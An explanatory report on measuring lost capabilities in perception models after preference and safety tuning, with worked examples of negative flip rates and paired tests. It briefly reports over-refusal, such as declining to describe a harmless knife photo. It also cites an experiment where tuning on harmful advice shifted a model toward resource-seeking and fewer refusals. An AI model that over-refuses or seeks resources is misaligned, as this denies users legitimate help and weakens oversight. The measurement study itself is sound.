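# Do perception models keep earlier capabilities after preference fine-tuning and safety tuning?

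## What are preference-tuned perception models, and what could they lose?

A perception model is a machine-learning model that identifies what is in an image or sensor scan, such as where the pedestrians are or which pixels belong to the road. Developers first train the model on labelled examples. Increasingly, they then train it further on judgements about which of two outputs is better (preference fine-tuning), on a computed reward that stands in for such judgements, or on examples meant to make it refuse harmful requests or avoid dangerous errors (safety tuning). This further training usually targets cases the model handles badly, but it changes the same network that handles other cases well, so the model can get worse at those as it improves on the targeted ones.

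Suppose a carmaker has a pedestrian detector that finds 90 of every 100 people in daylight and 60 at night. Annotators choose the better output from pairs of its outputs on night scenes, and the carmaker tunes the detector on their choices. The tuned detector finds 84 of every 100 people in daylight and 75 at night. On a test set with 100 people in each condition, the total found rises from 150 to 159, an overall improvement. But the detector now misses at least six people it used to find in daylight, and checking only the total or only the night scenes would not reveal this loss.

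Those figures are invented, but published studies do sometimes test tuned models only on night scenes. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two detectors trained on daytime street images, using real and synthetic night images. This was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given target outputs, not preference tuning. The study scored the original detectors on both day and night images, but the adapted ones only on night images. That suits its aim of improving detection at night, but it doesn't show whether the adapted detectors still work as well by day as the reference model, meaning the checkpoint just before the tuning.

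### What counts as a detection

Perception models fall into three broad families, and a detection means something different in each. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. On a camera image, each box is a rectangle. On a scan from LiDAR, the laser range-finder on many self-driving cars, each box is three-dimensional. *Reward Finetuning for Faster and More Accurate Unsupervised Object Discovery* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes each of these boxes with seven numbers, which give the three coordinates of its centre, its width, length and height, and its rotation. The user picks a confidence threshold, and every box that scores above it counts as a detection.

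A segmentation model labels pixels. In panoptic segmentation, every pixel gets a class and an instance number, so two people who overlap in the picture are labeled as two regions, and each region counts as a detection.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. If the user asks where the woman with the red umbrella is, the model can write the coordinates of a point or a box as digits in its answer, a task researchers call grounding. If the user only asks what the picture shows, the model may mention the woman in a sentence, and that mention counts as the detection because there is no box to check. A vision-language model can also decline to answer, which the other two families ordinarily cannot.

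Any test on boxes needs a rule for when a predicted box matches a labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, a labelled box around a pedestrian might be 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size might sit 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. George and colleagues accept a match at 0.5, so this box passes. Luo and colleagues also report results at 0.7, where it would count as a miss. If tuning pushed the box another four pixels to the right, the pedestrian would count as missed at 0.5 too, even though the model still responds to the person.

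Suppose a street scene contains ten labelled people, the detector returns eight boxes, and six of them each match a different person. Precision, the share of returned boxes that are correct, is 6/8 or 0.75. Recall, the share of labelled people that the detector finds, is 6/10 or 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. Researchers who work on pedestrian detection often report the miss rate, which is one minus recall.

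Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so both numbers depend on that setting as well as on the model. Mean average precision (mAP), a standard summary for detectors, deals with this by using the area under the precision–recall curve for each class, as Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*. mAP depends less on the absolute confidence scores than on whether better boxes rank higher.

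### From comparisons to a training objective

The best-known way to tune on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain that it differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because a person defines and refines the objective during training, instead of an engineer writing a reward function in advance. They trace the idea to work from 2011 on learning from pairwise preferences between behaviours.

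*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for language models. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then sample two outputs from the model for the same input and ask a person which is better. For a perception model, the input would be an image, perhaps with a question, and the outputs would be two sets of bounding boxes or two descriptions.

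From many such choices they fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a score r. The standard assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of two points means that people should pick A about 88% of the time. The reward model's loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made:

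loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the preferred output scores two points higher than the other output, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

The last stage trains the model itself. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model under training gives output y on input x, and p₀(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model. Training then maximises

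expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the outputs that the tuned model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The factor β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the tuned model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

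That list does not include preserving old abilities, which matters for the carmaker. Both terms average over the inputs in the tuning set, so if that set holds only night scenes, the formula does not penalize a change in daytime behaviour. The model uses most of the same network for night and day scenes, so a penalty on changes in one may well limit changes in the other, but how much a given β protects daytime behaviour has to be measured.

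Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that maximises the RLHF objective takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

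Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on the same input, the last term cancels. What remains is a loss on the model's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − β log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] )

At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2. Each step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the current model ranks incorrectly. The loss depends only on the margin between the two, so it also falls when both outputs become less likely but the rejected one drops faster. It does not directly constrain any output outside the pair.

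*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's outputs with one another. The model produces a group of outputs for one input, and each output receives a reward. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, a vision-language model might draw four boxes for one pedestrian, with IoUs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the IoU is the reward, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are roughly 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, while a KL term discourages the model from moving far from the reference model.

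If all four boxes had earned the same reward, their advantages would all be zero. The reward therefore provides no training signal from an easy daytime image on which every sampled answer is already right.

*DeepSeekMath* scored mathematical answers with a learned reward model. Work on perception more often uses a verifiable reward, computed by a rule that compares outputs with known answers. *Visual-RFT* (2025) bases its detection reward on box IoU, the model's stated confidence and the answer's format. *MedVision* (2025), on measurement and detection in medical images, samples eight answers per prompt, rewards correct format and good overlap, and sets the KL coefficient to 0.01. Its overlap measure also deducts for a misplaced centre and wrong proportions, so two boxes with equal IoU can earn different rewards.

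### Why an ordinary detector fits badly

RLHF, DPO and GRPO all assume a model that can give several different outputs for one input and assign a probability to each whole output. A language model can do both because it generates an answer one token (a word fragment or a digit) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities.

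A standard detector returns the same boxes every time it is run on the same image. Pinto and colleagues describe two common designs. One predicts a large, redundant collection of boxes and then discards the overlapping ones, and the other trains with a loss over the whole set of boxes at once. In both, a score of 0.8 on a box is roughly a probability, but only for that box, and the coordinates usually come out as single numbers with no spread around them. Neither design gives a probability for the whole list of boxes, so the ratio p/p₀ in the DPO loss and the KL penalty are both undefined. Luo and colleagues raise the same problem for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that many RLHF systems use, because it needs a probabilistic output and detectors mostly learn by fitting coordinates directly.

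One solution is to change the detector. Pinto and colleagues use a model that writes the boxes as a sequence of tokens, with each coordinate rounded to one of 1,000 values and one token each for the class and the confidence. Such a model can produce two different lists of boxes for the same image. They score both lists and use the difference in reward to decide how much to raise or lower the probability of the first. For panoptic segmentation, they use a model that writes 256 tokens, which a second network decodes into a map of the pixels. *Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) applies DPO to segmentation by comparing candidate masks, called proposals.

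Luo and colleagues introduce random variation outside the detector, so their method works with any 3D detector. They randomly shift and resize the boxes the detector proposes, score the results, and keep the best as targets for ordinary training. Neither their method nor the update rule of Pinto and colleagues includes a KL term, so anything that keeps the models close to their starting point, such as a small learning rate, lies outside the objective.

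A vision-language model that writes its bounding boxes as text needs none of these workarounds, which probably partly explains why research on preference-tuned perception relies so heavily on such models. This difference is also a reason to be careful about applying their results to the detector in a car.

### Whose preference?

None of these formulas fixes where the judgement comes from, and papers use the word "preference" for at least four different sources.

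In the simplest case, people compare outputs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models, puts the cost of their judgements at hundreds of thousands of dollars or millions. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also points out that the chosen answer is often better only relative to the alternative. With a perception model, both outputs for a night scene may miss the same cyclist, and the annotator will pick the one with fewer boxes around nonexistent objects. Training then favours an output that misses the cyclist.

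The single score poses a further problem. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways human preferences violate the assumptions behind it: they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the score combines into one. For a detector, a single score fixes how many false alarms count as much as one missed pedestrian.

Many teams replace the human judges with another AI model. Lambert notes that nobody outside the leading developers knows how they balance human and AI judgements. The obvious risk for perception is that the AI judge has the same weakness as the model being trained. A judge that cannot detect a dark figure at the kerb will mark down an output that draws a box around it.

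A hand-written heuristic can also replace the human annotator. Luo and colleagues use heuristics to "mimic human feedback" on LiDAR boxes. A box scores well if it is the size of a typical car, pedestrian, cyclist or truck, its edges lie near the laser points, and it encloses many moving points and few background points. This saves annotation costs, because no person compares outputs and training uses no labelled boxes. But a box around an unusually shaped vehicle scores worse, however well it fits.

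The fourth source is the verifiable reward, a rule that checks the model's output against labels. Pinto and colleagues mostly use standard evaluation metrics as rewards and mention human feedback as a possible extension. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) also uses rule-based rewards, but introduces them with the phrase "preference alignment algorithms". Kaufmann and colleagues would not count such work as RLHF, because their survey covers only methods in which human feedback is the sole source of truth about the objective.

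A rule-based reward can also fail to penalize some errors. The IoU part of the *Visual-RFT* reward averages over the boxes that the model returns, so it does not fall when the model leaves a person out. *Visual Reasoning Tracer* (2025), which rewards a model for locating several objects, averages over matched pairs and then subtracts a penalty for whatever remains unmatched. Two papers can therefore both report training "with an IoU reward" when only one of the rewards discourages the kind of miss that the carmaker fears.

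Mixed cases are common. *CheXPO* (2025) tunes a vision-language model for chest X-rays with DPO and defines the preferred answer as the one humans prefer. But it obtains its pairs through automated mining and constructed counterfactual rationales, and describes the domain knowledge behind them as "implicit preference signals". Using a learned reward model doesn't prove that the preferences came from human judgement either, since the one in *DeepSeekMath* was trained on data labelled by a correctness rule.

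The source of the preference signal also affects how to interpret a loss. If annotators preferred sparser, tidier output, a drop in recall may be what they asked for, whether or not it is desirable. But if the model was rewarded for overlap with labels, that preference can't explain a drop in overlap on ordinary images like those used for tuning.

### Three kinds of loss

In this report, regression means getting worse at something the reference model did well, not the statistical method. The simplest kind occurs within the task the model was tuned on. For example, the carmaker's detector finds more people at night overall but misses some night-time pedestrians it used to find. Average scores hide these losses, so some researchers measure the negative flip rate, which is the share of all test items that flip from right to wrong.

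Forgetting is a drop in performance on tasks or inputs that the tuning did not target. The detector might get worse at finding bicycles, or a vision-language model tuned to draw boxes might describe scenes less well. *MedVision* trains in stages, on two measurement tasks and then on detection, with each stage starting from the previous checkpoint. In any such sequence, later stages could erode what the model learned in earlier ones. The missed daytime pedestrians count as both a regression and forgetting, because the task is the same but the tuning targeted only nighttime inputs.

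Researchers do not always mean the same thing by catastrophic forgetting. *Seeing Objects in dark with Continual Contrastive Learning* (2021), an early paper on adapting detectors to nighttime, uses the term for the loss of information essential for object detection itself, and adds a penalty to counter it.

In the third kind of loss, the model no longer gives an answer. After safety tuning, a vision-language model may refuse to describe a harmless photograph of a kitchen knife (over-refusal) or reply that it cannot tell, although it could have located the knife correctly. A detector cannot refuse, but something similar happens when tuning lowers its confidence scores. The box around a pedestrian is still in the raw output but now falls below the threshold. On a recall chart, this looks the same as a detector that no longer responds to the pedestrian. Lowering the threshold may restore the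 detection if the box is still in the raw output, but it won't help if the detector no longer responds.

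## How is a loss measured against the model before tuning?

To find any of these losses, developers have to run the reference model and the tuned model on the same test items and compare the results item by item, because averages can hide the losses.

Every item falls into one of four groups:

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | kept | lost (negative flip) |
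| Reference model wrong | gained (positive flip) | still wrong |

The change in accuracy is the share of items the model gained (wrong before tuning, right after) minus the share it lost (right before, wrong after). Items it got right both times cancel out. A rise of 2 points could mean that the model gained 2% of the items and lost none, or that it gained 12% and lost 10%. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same average forgetting, although one flips 1 item in 10 from right to wrong and the other 3 in 10.

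Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the lost share as the negative flip rate (NFR):

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(new prediction ≠ label and old prediction = label)

The sum runs over all N test items, and the indicator 1(·) equals one when both conditions hold and zero otherwise. (FlipGuard, a method for limiting flips during preference tuning, uses a looser definition.)

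The negative flip rate (NFR), the share of images that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong, has been measured on image classifiers, mostly with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a small network, ResNet-18, with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%. The NFR was still 4.89%, so the new network must have corrected errors on about 9.3% of all images to achieve a net gain of 4.4 points. Flips also occur when accuracy stays the same. Two copies of ResNet-152 with different random starting values both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was right on half of those images, swapping one for the other would give an NFR of 5.2%.

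The networks in those comparisons were trained from scratch, whereas preference tuning starts from the model it is meant to improve. That may reduce negative flips, but it doesn't prevent them. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights on photographs of plants and animals, the NFR between them was 7.77%. They also found negative flips when they fine-tuned the old model itself on new data.

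An NFR of 3% means different things for a model with a 40% error rate and one with 5%, because a model that makes few errors has little room to flip. Yan and colleagues therefore also report a relative NFR, which divides the NFR by (1 − old error rate) × (new error rate), the NFR expected if the two models made their errors independently. For the move from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the relative NFR is 27%. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) added new classes to an ImageNet classifier without countermeasures and measured an NFR of 9.15% on the original classes, even though the error rate on those classes rose by only 2.85 points.

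The same cancellation can occur in a vision-language model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author preprint, starts with a small model that had already had SFT on multiple-choice questions about images and compares ways of teaching it to decline unanswerable ones. The training used abstention examples, not preferences. One method lowered accuracy on the 5,626 answerable questions by 0.37 points, the net result of 62 lost answers and 41 corrected ones. In this case, the model was more likely to lose answers it had learned recently. It lost 17 of the 57 answers that the earlier SFT had newly corrected (30%), but only about 1% of the other answers it had been getting right.

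*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined whether signals that need no labelled test set can predict which items will flip in language models. The signals included the model's confidence and the KL divergence between the old and new versions' outputs. None of them worked universally, so a small KL divergence can't replace the four-way table.

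### Counting lost objects

A classifier gives one answer per image, so each image is an item. A detector returns a list of boxes, and its lists before and after tuning may differ in length, so the measure needs adapting. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) adapted it for image search by counting queries that the old system answered correctly and the upgraded one did not. For detection, the natural item to count is the annotated object.

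The evaluator runs the reference and tuned detectors on the same images and discards every box below the confidence threshold. For each detector separately, the evaluator then matches the remaining boxes to annotated objects of the same class, allowing one box per object and requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. Each object goes in one cell of the table according to whether each detector found or missed it. The NFR is the number of objects that the reference detector found and the tuned detector missed, divided by the number of annotated objects. The same procedure works for regions returned by a panoptic segmentation model.

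Matching the old boxes directly to the new ones would be a mistake, because it would measure how much the detectors agree and would count it as a loss when tuning removed a false alarm.

Some flips are artefacts of matching. If two people stand close together and the detector draws one box across both, a small shift can change which person gets the match. The table then shows one person lost and one gained, although the detector still finds one of the two. An object can also flip because its IoU fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Recording why each object was lost is therefore useful. The tuned detector may still return a box there with too little overlap, the wrong class or too low a score, or it may return nothing. For a car that has to brake, a slightly misplaced box is a much smaller problem than no box.

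False alarms need a separate count from missed objects because they don't match any annotated object. One workable rule is to call a false box new if it overlaps no false box from the reference model. If the two counts were added together, ten fewer false alarms would cancel out ten more missed pedestrians. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the same two kinds of error in malware detectors, where a negative flip can mean that the updated detector blocks a legitimate program or that it misses malware it used to catch.

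The confidence threshold can produce flips by itself. If tuning lowered all scores by a similar amount, including those of false alarms, lowering the threshold to match would restore the lost pedestrians and keep the number of false alarms about the same. This effect can be large. In Zhang's experiment, a small classifier decided when the vision-language model should abstain, and at its default threshold it suppressed 298 correct answers. With the same classifier and model, a threshold chosen on separate images to limit such losses reduced that number to 8, but it also reduced the share of unanswerable questions caught from 92% to 74%.

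A developer can defensibly set the detection threshold in two ways, which measure different things. Keeping the old threshold shows what users will experience if the carmaker swaps the model and changes nothing else. Choosing a threshold for each model so that both produce, say, one false alarm per ten images shows whether the tuned model has become worse at telling people from background. The developer should choose those thresholds on images outside the test set so that the test results don't influence them. mAP avoids the choice of a single threshold, but it is an average and doesn't show which objects the tuned model no longer detects.

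A vision-language model that writes coordinates as text usually has no such threshold, but its measured score also depends on the prompt, the sampling method and the program that reads the answer. If tuning taught the model to write coordinates as fractions of the image width and the scoring program reads them as pixels, every object will count as lost. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with text. Some tuned models answered a multiple-choice question with the number itself instead of the letter beside it, so the measured forgetting depended heavily on how the scoring program extracted answers.

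Test settings can hide a loss as well as create one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model declined chances to expand its own resources. Its behaviour differed from that of a model tuned only on correct advice by about 1 point when it reasoned before answering, and by 30 points with reasoning switched off. The experiment concerned behaviour, not perception, but many vision-language models also have a reasoning setting, and results in one mode may not hold in the other.

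### A worked example

Suppose the carmaker's test set contains 9,000 easy objects, such as pedestrians in daylight, and 1,000 hard ones, such as pedestrians at night. The carmaker has tuned the detector on comparisons of its outputs on hard scenes and has set the thresholds of the original and tuned detectors to give the same false alarm rate.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated objects | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
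| Found by both models | 8,280 | 360 | 8,640 |
| Lost | 270 | 40 | 310 |
| Gained | 180 | 340 | 520 |
| Missed by both models | 270 | 260 | 530 |
| Recall before tuning | 95.0% | 40.0% | 89.5% |
| Recall after tuning | 94.0% | 70.0% | 91.6% |
| NFR | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Overall recall rises by 2.1 points and recall on hard objects rises by 30 points, but the tuned detector misses 310 objects that the reference model found. Those are 3.1% of all objects and 3.5% of the reference model's 8,950 detections. Recall on easy objects falls from 95% to 94%. A report that gave only the two gains would omit these losses and make the tuning look like a clear success.

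The choice of denominator matters most on the hard slice, the part of the test set that the reference model handles badly. The reference model found only 400 of the 1,000 hard objects, and the tuned model misses 40 of those 400. This gives an NFR of 4%, close to the 3% on easy objects, but the tuned model has lost a tenth of the hard objects that the reference model found. After tuning for night scenes, the detector misses one in ten of the night-time pedestrians it could already find, even though it finds far more of them in total.

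The overall figure also depends on how many hard objects the test set contains. With a 1-point fall on easy objects and a 30-point rise on hard ones, the two changes cancel out when 1 object in 31 is hard. In the test set, 1 in 10 is hard, so the overall figure rises. If 1 in 50 is hard on the roads where the cars drive, the tuned detector finds fewer people there than the old one did.

The slices have to be based on something like the time of day, the distance or how much of the person is visible, not on the reference model's results on the test set. If the carmaker defined "hard" as every object the reference model missed in this test, results on hard objects could only improve and results on the rest could only get worse, so any retrained detector would seem to gain on hard cases and lose on easy ones.

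### Could chance explain the difference?

For paired right-or-wrong results, the standard check is McNemar's test. It ignores the items on which both models did equally well and asks whether the losses and gains are too uneven to be a coincidence. With b items lost and c gained, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For the easy objects, the statistic is (270 − 180)² / 450 = 18. If changed objects were equally likely to change in either direction, it would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 18 about twice in 100,000 tries.

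Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive. Because the carmaker tested both models on the same 9,000 easy objects, the standard error of the 1-point drop is about 0.24 points. With a separate sample of 9,000 for each model, it would be about 0.34.

McNemar's test compares the number of losses with the number of gains. If the detector had lost 270 easy objects and gained 270 others, the statistic would be zero, even though 3% of the objects had gone from found to missed. A developer who wants to know whether the detector kept its earlier detections has to look at b, the number of losses.

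The calculation also assumes that objects are independent, but objects in the same photograph share the same light, rain on the lens and camera angle. If tuning makes the detector fail on one crowded, backlit crossing, it may miss 30 people it used to detect, so the 270 losses could come from a few dozen images. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, cites work by Miller showing that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated samples of the same item. If the standard error for the easy objects tripled, the statistic of 18 would shrink to 2, and chance could plausibly explain the drop.

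The usual remedy is to resample whole images. A program draws images at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. For each image drawn, it includes all the objects and both models' results on them. The program recalculates the losses, the gains and the change in recall, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure gives its confidence interval. If the test images are video frames, the program should draw whole drives instead, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

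Zhang uses 2,000 such resamples over groups of related images. Of the 57 answers that SFT had newly corrected, one abstention method kept 55 and another kept 40, a difference of 26 percentage points. But those answers came from only 28 groups of images, and the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 7 to 49 points.

### Lucky guesses and average scores

Many tests of vision-language models use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which are another source of false flips. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess correctly before tuning and wrongly afterwards, and the table will count this as a loss even though the model never knew the answer. Harmon and colleagues point out that two models answering yes-or-no questions at random would produce an NFR of 25%, because the first model guesses half the questions correctly and the second gets half of those wrong.

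Their correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. On average, a guessing model makes k − 1 wrong guesses for each right one. A model with accuracy a is wrong on a share 1 − a of the questions, so it must have guessed correctly on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1). The flips to expect from guessing alone are then

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

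and the adjusted forgetting is

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

where F is the raw share of questions that went from right to wrong, which is the same quantity as the NFR. The corresponding formula for gains subtracts the same amount, (1 − a_before) × (1 − a_after)/(k − 1). The correction therefore leaves the net change alone unless one of the adjusted figures reaches zero.

In their example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, so raw forgetting is 10%. Chance accounts for 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2%, which leaves 8%. The paper prints "about 6%", which does not follow from its formula. They also calculate the most a model could forget, which is the share of questions it could answer without guessing beforehand, (k × a_before − 1)/(k − 1). Here that is 73%, because about 7 of the 80 points came from lucky guesses.

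The correction can remove too much because it treats guesses before and after tuning as independent. A vision-language model that answers "yes" whenever it is unsure will often guess the same way both times, so the formula subtracts more chance flips than actually occur and hides some real losses. Harmon and colleagues also note that even corrected forgetting may reflect knowledge that the model still has but no longer produces in response to the test question. Bounding boxes hardly need the correction, since a randomly placed box will rarely overlap an object enough to count as correct.

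Many studies publish only benchmark averages, which don't allow anyone to count flips. For those cases there is an aggregate measure. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define forgetting as

mean benchmark score of the reference model − mean benchmark score of the tuned model

The loss, often called the alignment tax, is the model's mean benchmark score before tuning minus its mean score after. One study applied this measure to language models tuned by DPO on human preference data, using five text benchmarks for general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. Training on the full set of harmlessness comparisons lowered the mean for Llama-3.1-8B from 76.86 to 71.44, a loss of 5.42 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.49 points on the same data.

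Aggregate forgetting is easy to compute and to compare across studies, but it averages over the items in each benchmark and then over the benchmarks. If a vision-language model drops 8 points on grounding and gains 2 points on each of four other tests, its aggregate forgetting is zero. A positive figure shows that the model got worse at something, but readers can learn very little from a figure near zero about what the model kept.

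### Choosing the baseline

To find out whether the model lost anything in tuning, the developer has to compare it with the reference model. Comparing it with an earlier checkpoint mixes the effects of several training stages. In Zhang's experiment, the main method raised the rate of correct abstention by 7.30 points over the checkpoint it started from, but by only 5.50 points over the original model, because the SFT in between had lowered that rate. The SFT had also gained 57 answers and lost 29. A developer who compared the final model with the original would attribute those changes to the abstention stage.

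Comparison with the reference model measures the loss but doesn't explain it. When the carmaker tunes its detector on preferences over night scenes, it changes the training images and the objective, and adds many training steps. To separate these effects, it can train a second copy of the reference model with ordinary SFT on the same night images for the same number of steps, using the preferred outputs as targets. If that copy loses as many daytime pedestrians, the choice of images is the likelier cause, and a different preference method probably won't help much. If it loses far fewer, the preference objective is contributing to the loss.

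Kaplan's experiments on medical advice show why it helps to compare a fine-tuned model with a copy tuned on harmless data as well as with the original. The unmodified language model refused 87% of harmful requests. A copy fine-tuned on harmful advice refused 62%, and a copy fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions refused 79%. The difference between harmful and correct advice therefore accounts for only about 16 points of the 25-point drop. The other 8 or so may come from fine-tuning itself, although Kaplan cautions that with only 35 questions this smaller difference is within the noise.

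Measuring a loss also requires knowing how much the results vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan had each model answer every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between two models on that test would be weak evidence that they really differ. *evalci* notes more generally that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

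This noise affects flip counts more than averages. If a vision-language model samples its answers from its output probabilities and gets a certain kind of question right 90% of the time, two runs of the unchanged model will give an NFR of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, on those questions. Its accuracy will be about the same both times, because the gains cancel the losses. The useful comparison is therefore between the tuned model's NFR and the NFR from a repeat run of the reference model. An automatic judge that scores descriptions inconsistently has the same effect. Kaplan's scorer gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same replies, but the remaining 1.5% can still show up as flips.

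An ordinary detector has no such randomness, so a repeat run gives a noise floor of about zero. Its variation comes from training, and measuring it requires repeating the tuning with a different random seed. Yan and colleagues estimated an NFR of 5.2% for two equally accurate networks, which suggests that this variation can be substantial, though two tuned copies of one detector probably differ less than two networks trained from scratch. If the carmaker tunes its detector three times and easy recall falls each time, the tuning probably caused the fall. If the three detectors miss mostly different pedestrians, though, chance largely determines which ones each detector misses. The pedestrians that all three miss are the best place to look for a systematic cause.

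The noise floor helps find the cause of a loss, but a seed-related loss can still be harmful. The carmaker ships one detector, and a pedestrian it misses is in danger even if another seed would have produced a detector that found them.

### Setting the limit in advance

How much loss is acceptable depends on what the model is for, so no statistical test can determine it. The developer has to set the largest acceptable loss for each slice and should do so before seeing any results, because it is easy afterwards to find a limit that the model happens to meet. Kaplan compares his results with a margin of 5 points either way but acknowledges that he did not set it before taking the measurements.

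Zhang did set a rule for accuracy in advance. A method passes only if it clearly improves abstention and the whole 95% interval for the change in accuracy on answerable questions lies above −1 point. Plain SFT on abstention examples failed because it lowered accuracy by 1.90 points, with an interval from 1.01 to 2.84. The method that lost 62 answers and corrected 41 passed, because the rule is based on the net change. For his own method, Zhang instead limits the number of lost answers, either to none or to 0.5% of the answerable questions in a calibration set. This kind of limit is better for earlier detections, because gains elsewhere cannot offset a loss.

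Requiring the whole interval to stay within the limit means that a tuned model passes only when the test rules out a larger loss. If a model instead passed unless the test found a significant drop, a small test set would make passing easier because it is less likely to detect a real drop. In the worked example, suppose the carmaker will accept a fall of at most 1 point on easy objects. The measured fall is exactly 1 point, but the interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 points even if the objects were independent, so the detector fails.

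The test set also has to be large enough to detect a loss that matters. Kaplan uses the usual figure of 2.8 standard errors for the smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time. For the easy objects, that is about 0.7 points if they are independent, but 2 points if grouping by image triples the standard error. In the second case, the test set is too small to enforce a 1-point limit reliably. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so cutting this one to a third would take nine times as many images.

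Counting every miss equally is rarely right for a car. The carmaker can instead give each annotated object a weight and add up the weights of the objects lost. If a pedestrian within braking distance has a weight of 10, every other object has a weight of 1, and 20 of the 270 easy objects the tuned detector lost were such pedestrians, the weighted loss is 200 + 250 = 450. Another version that lost 300 easy objects, including only 5 such pedestrians, would have a weighted loss of 50 + 295 = 345 and would be the safer choice despite its higher NFR.

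The number 10 is a judgement that people will disagree about. For the most serious misses, the carmaker can avoid the argument by setting a separate limit of zero. Even then, finding no losses in a test does not prove that none will occur. Zhang chose a threshold at which the model lost no correct answers in 183 groups of images. He calculated, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a loss in a new group from the same source could still be as high as 1.6%.

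## Do detectors and segmentation models keep earlier detections after reward or preference tuning?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that answers this question directly, by tuning an object detector on people's comparisons of its outputs and then counting the annotated objects it found before tuning but missed afterwards. The nearest studies each lack at least one part of this experiment.

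Pinto and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and *Visual-RFT* used computed rewards to tune models that detect objects. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *HPTP*, used human choices, but their model predicts where vehicles will move and doesn't detect them. The other three studies tuned segmentation models on preference pairs, with a stand-in for the human annotator. *Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* and Konwer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing SAM with Efficient Prompting and Preference Optimization*, used a program that chooses by comparing each output with the labels. Jang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement*, used what they call an oracle.

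| Study | Source of the signal | Model | Compared with | Main results split by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
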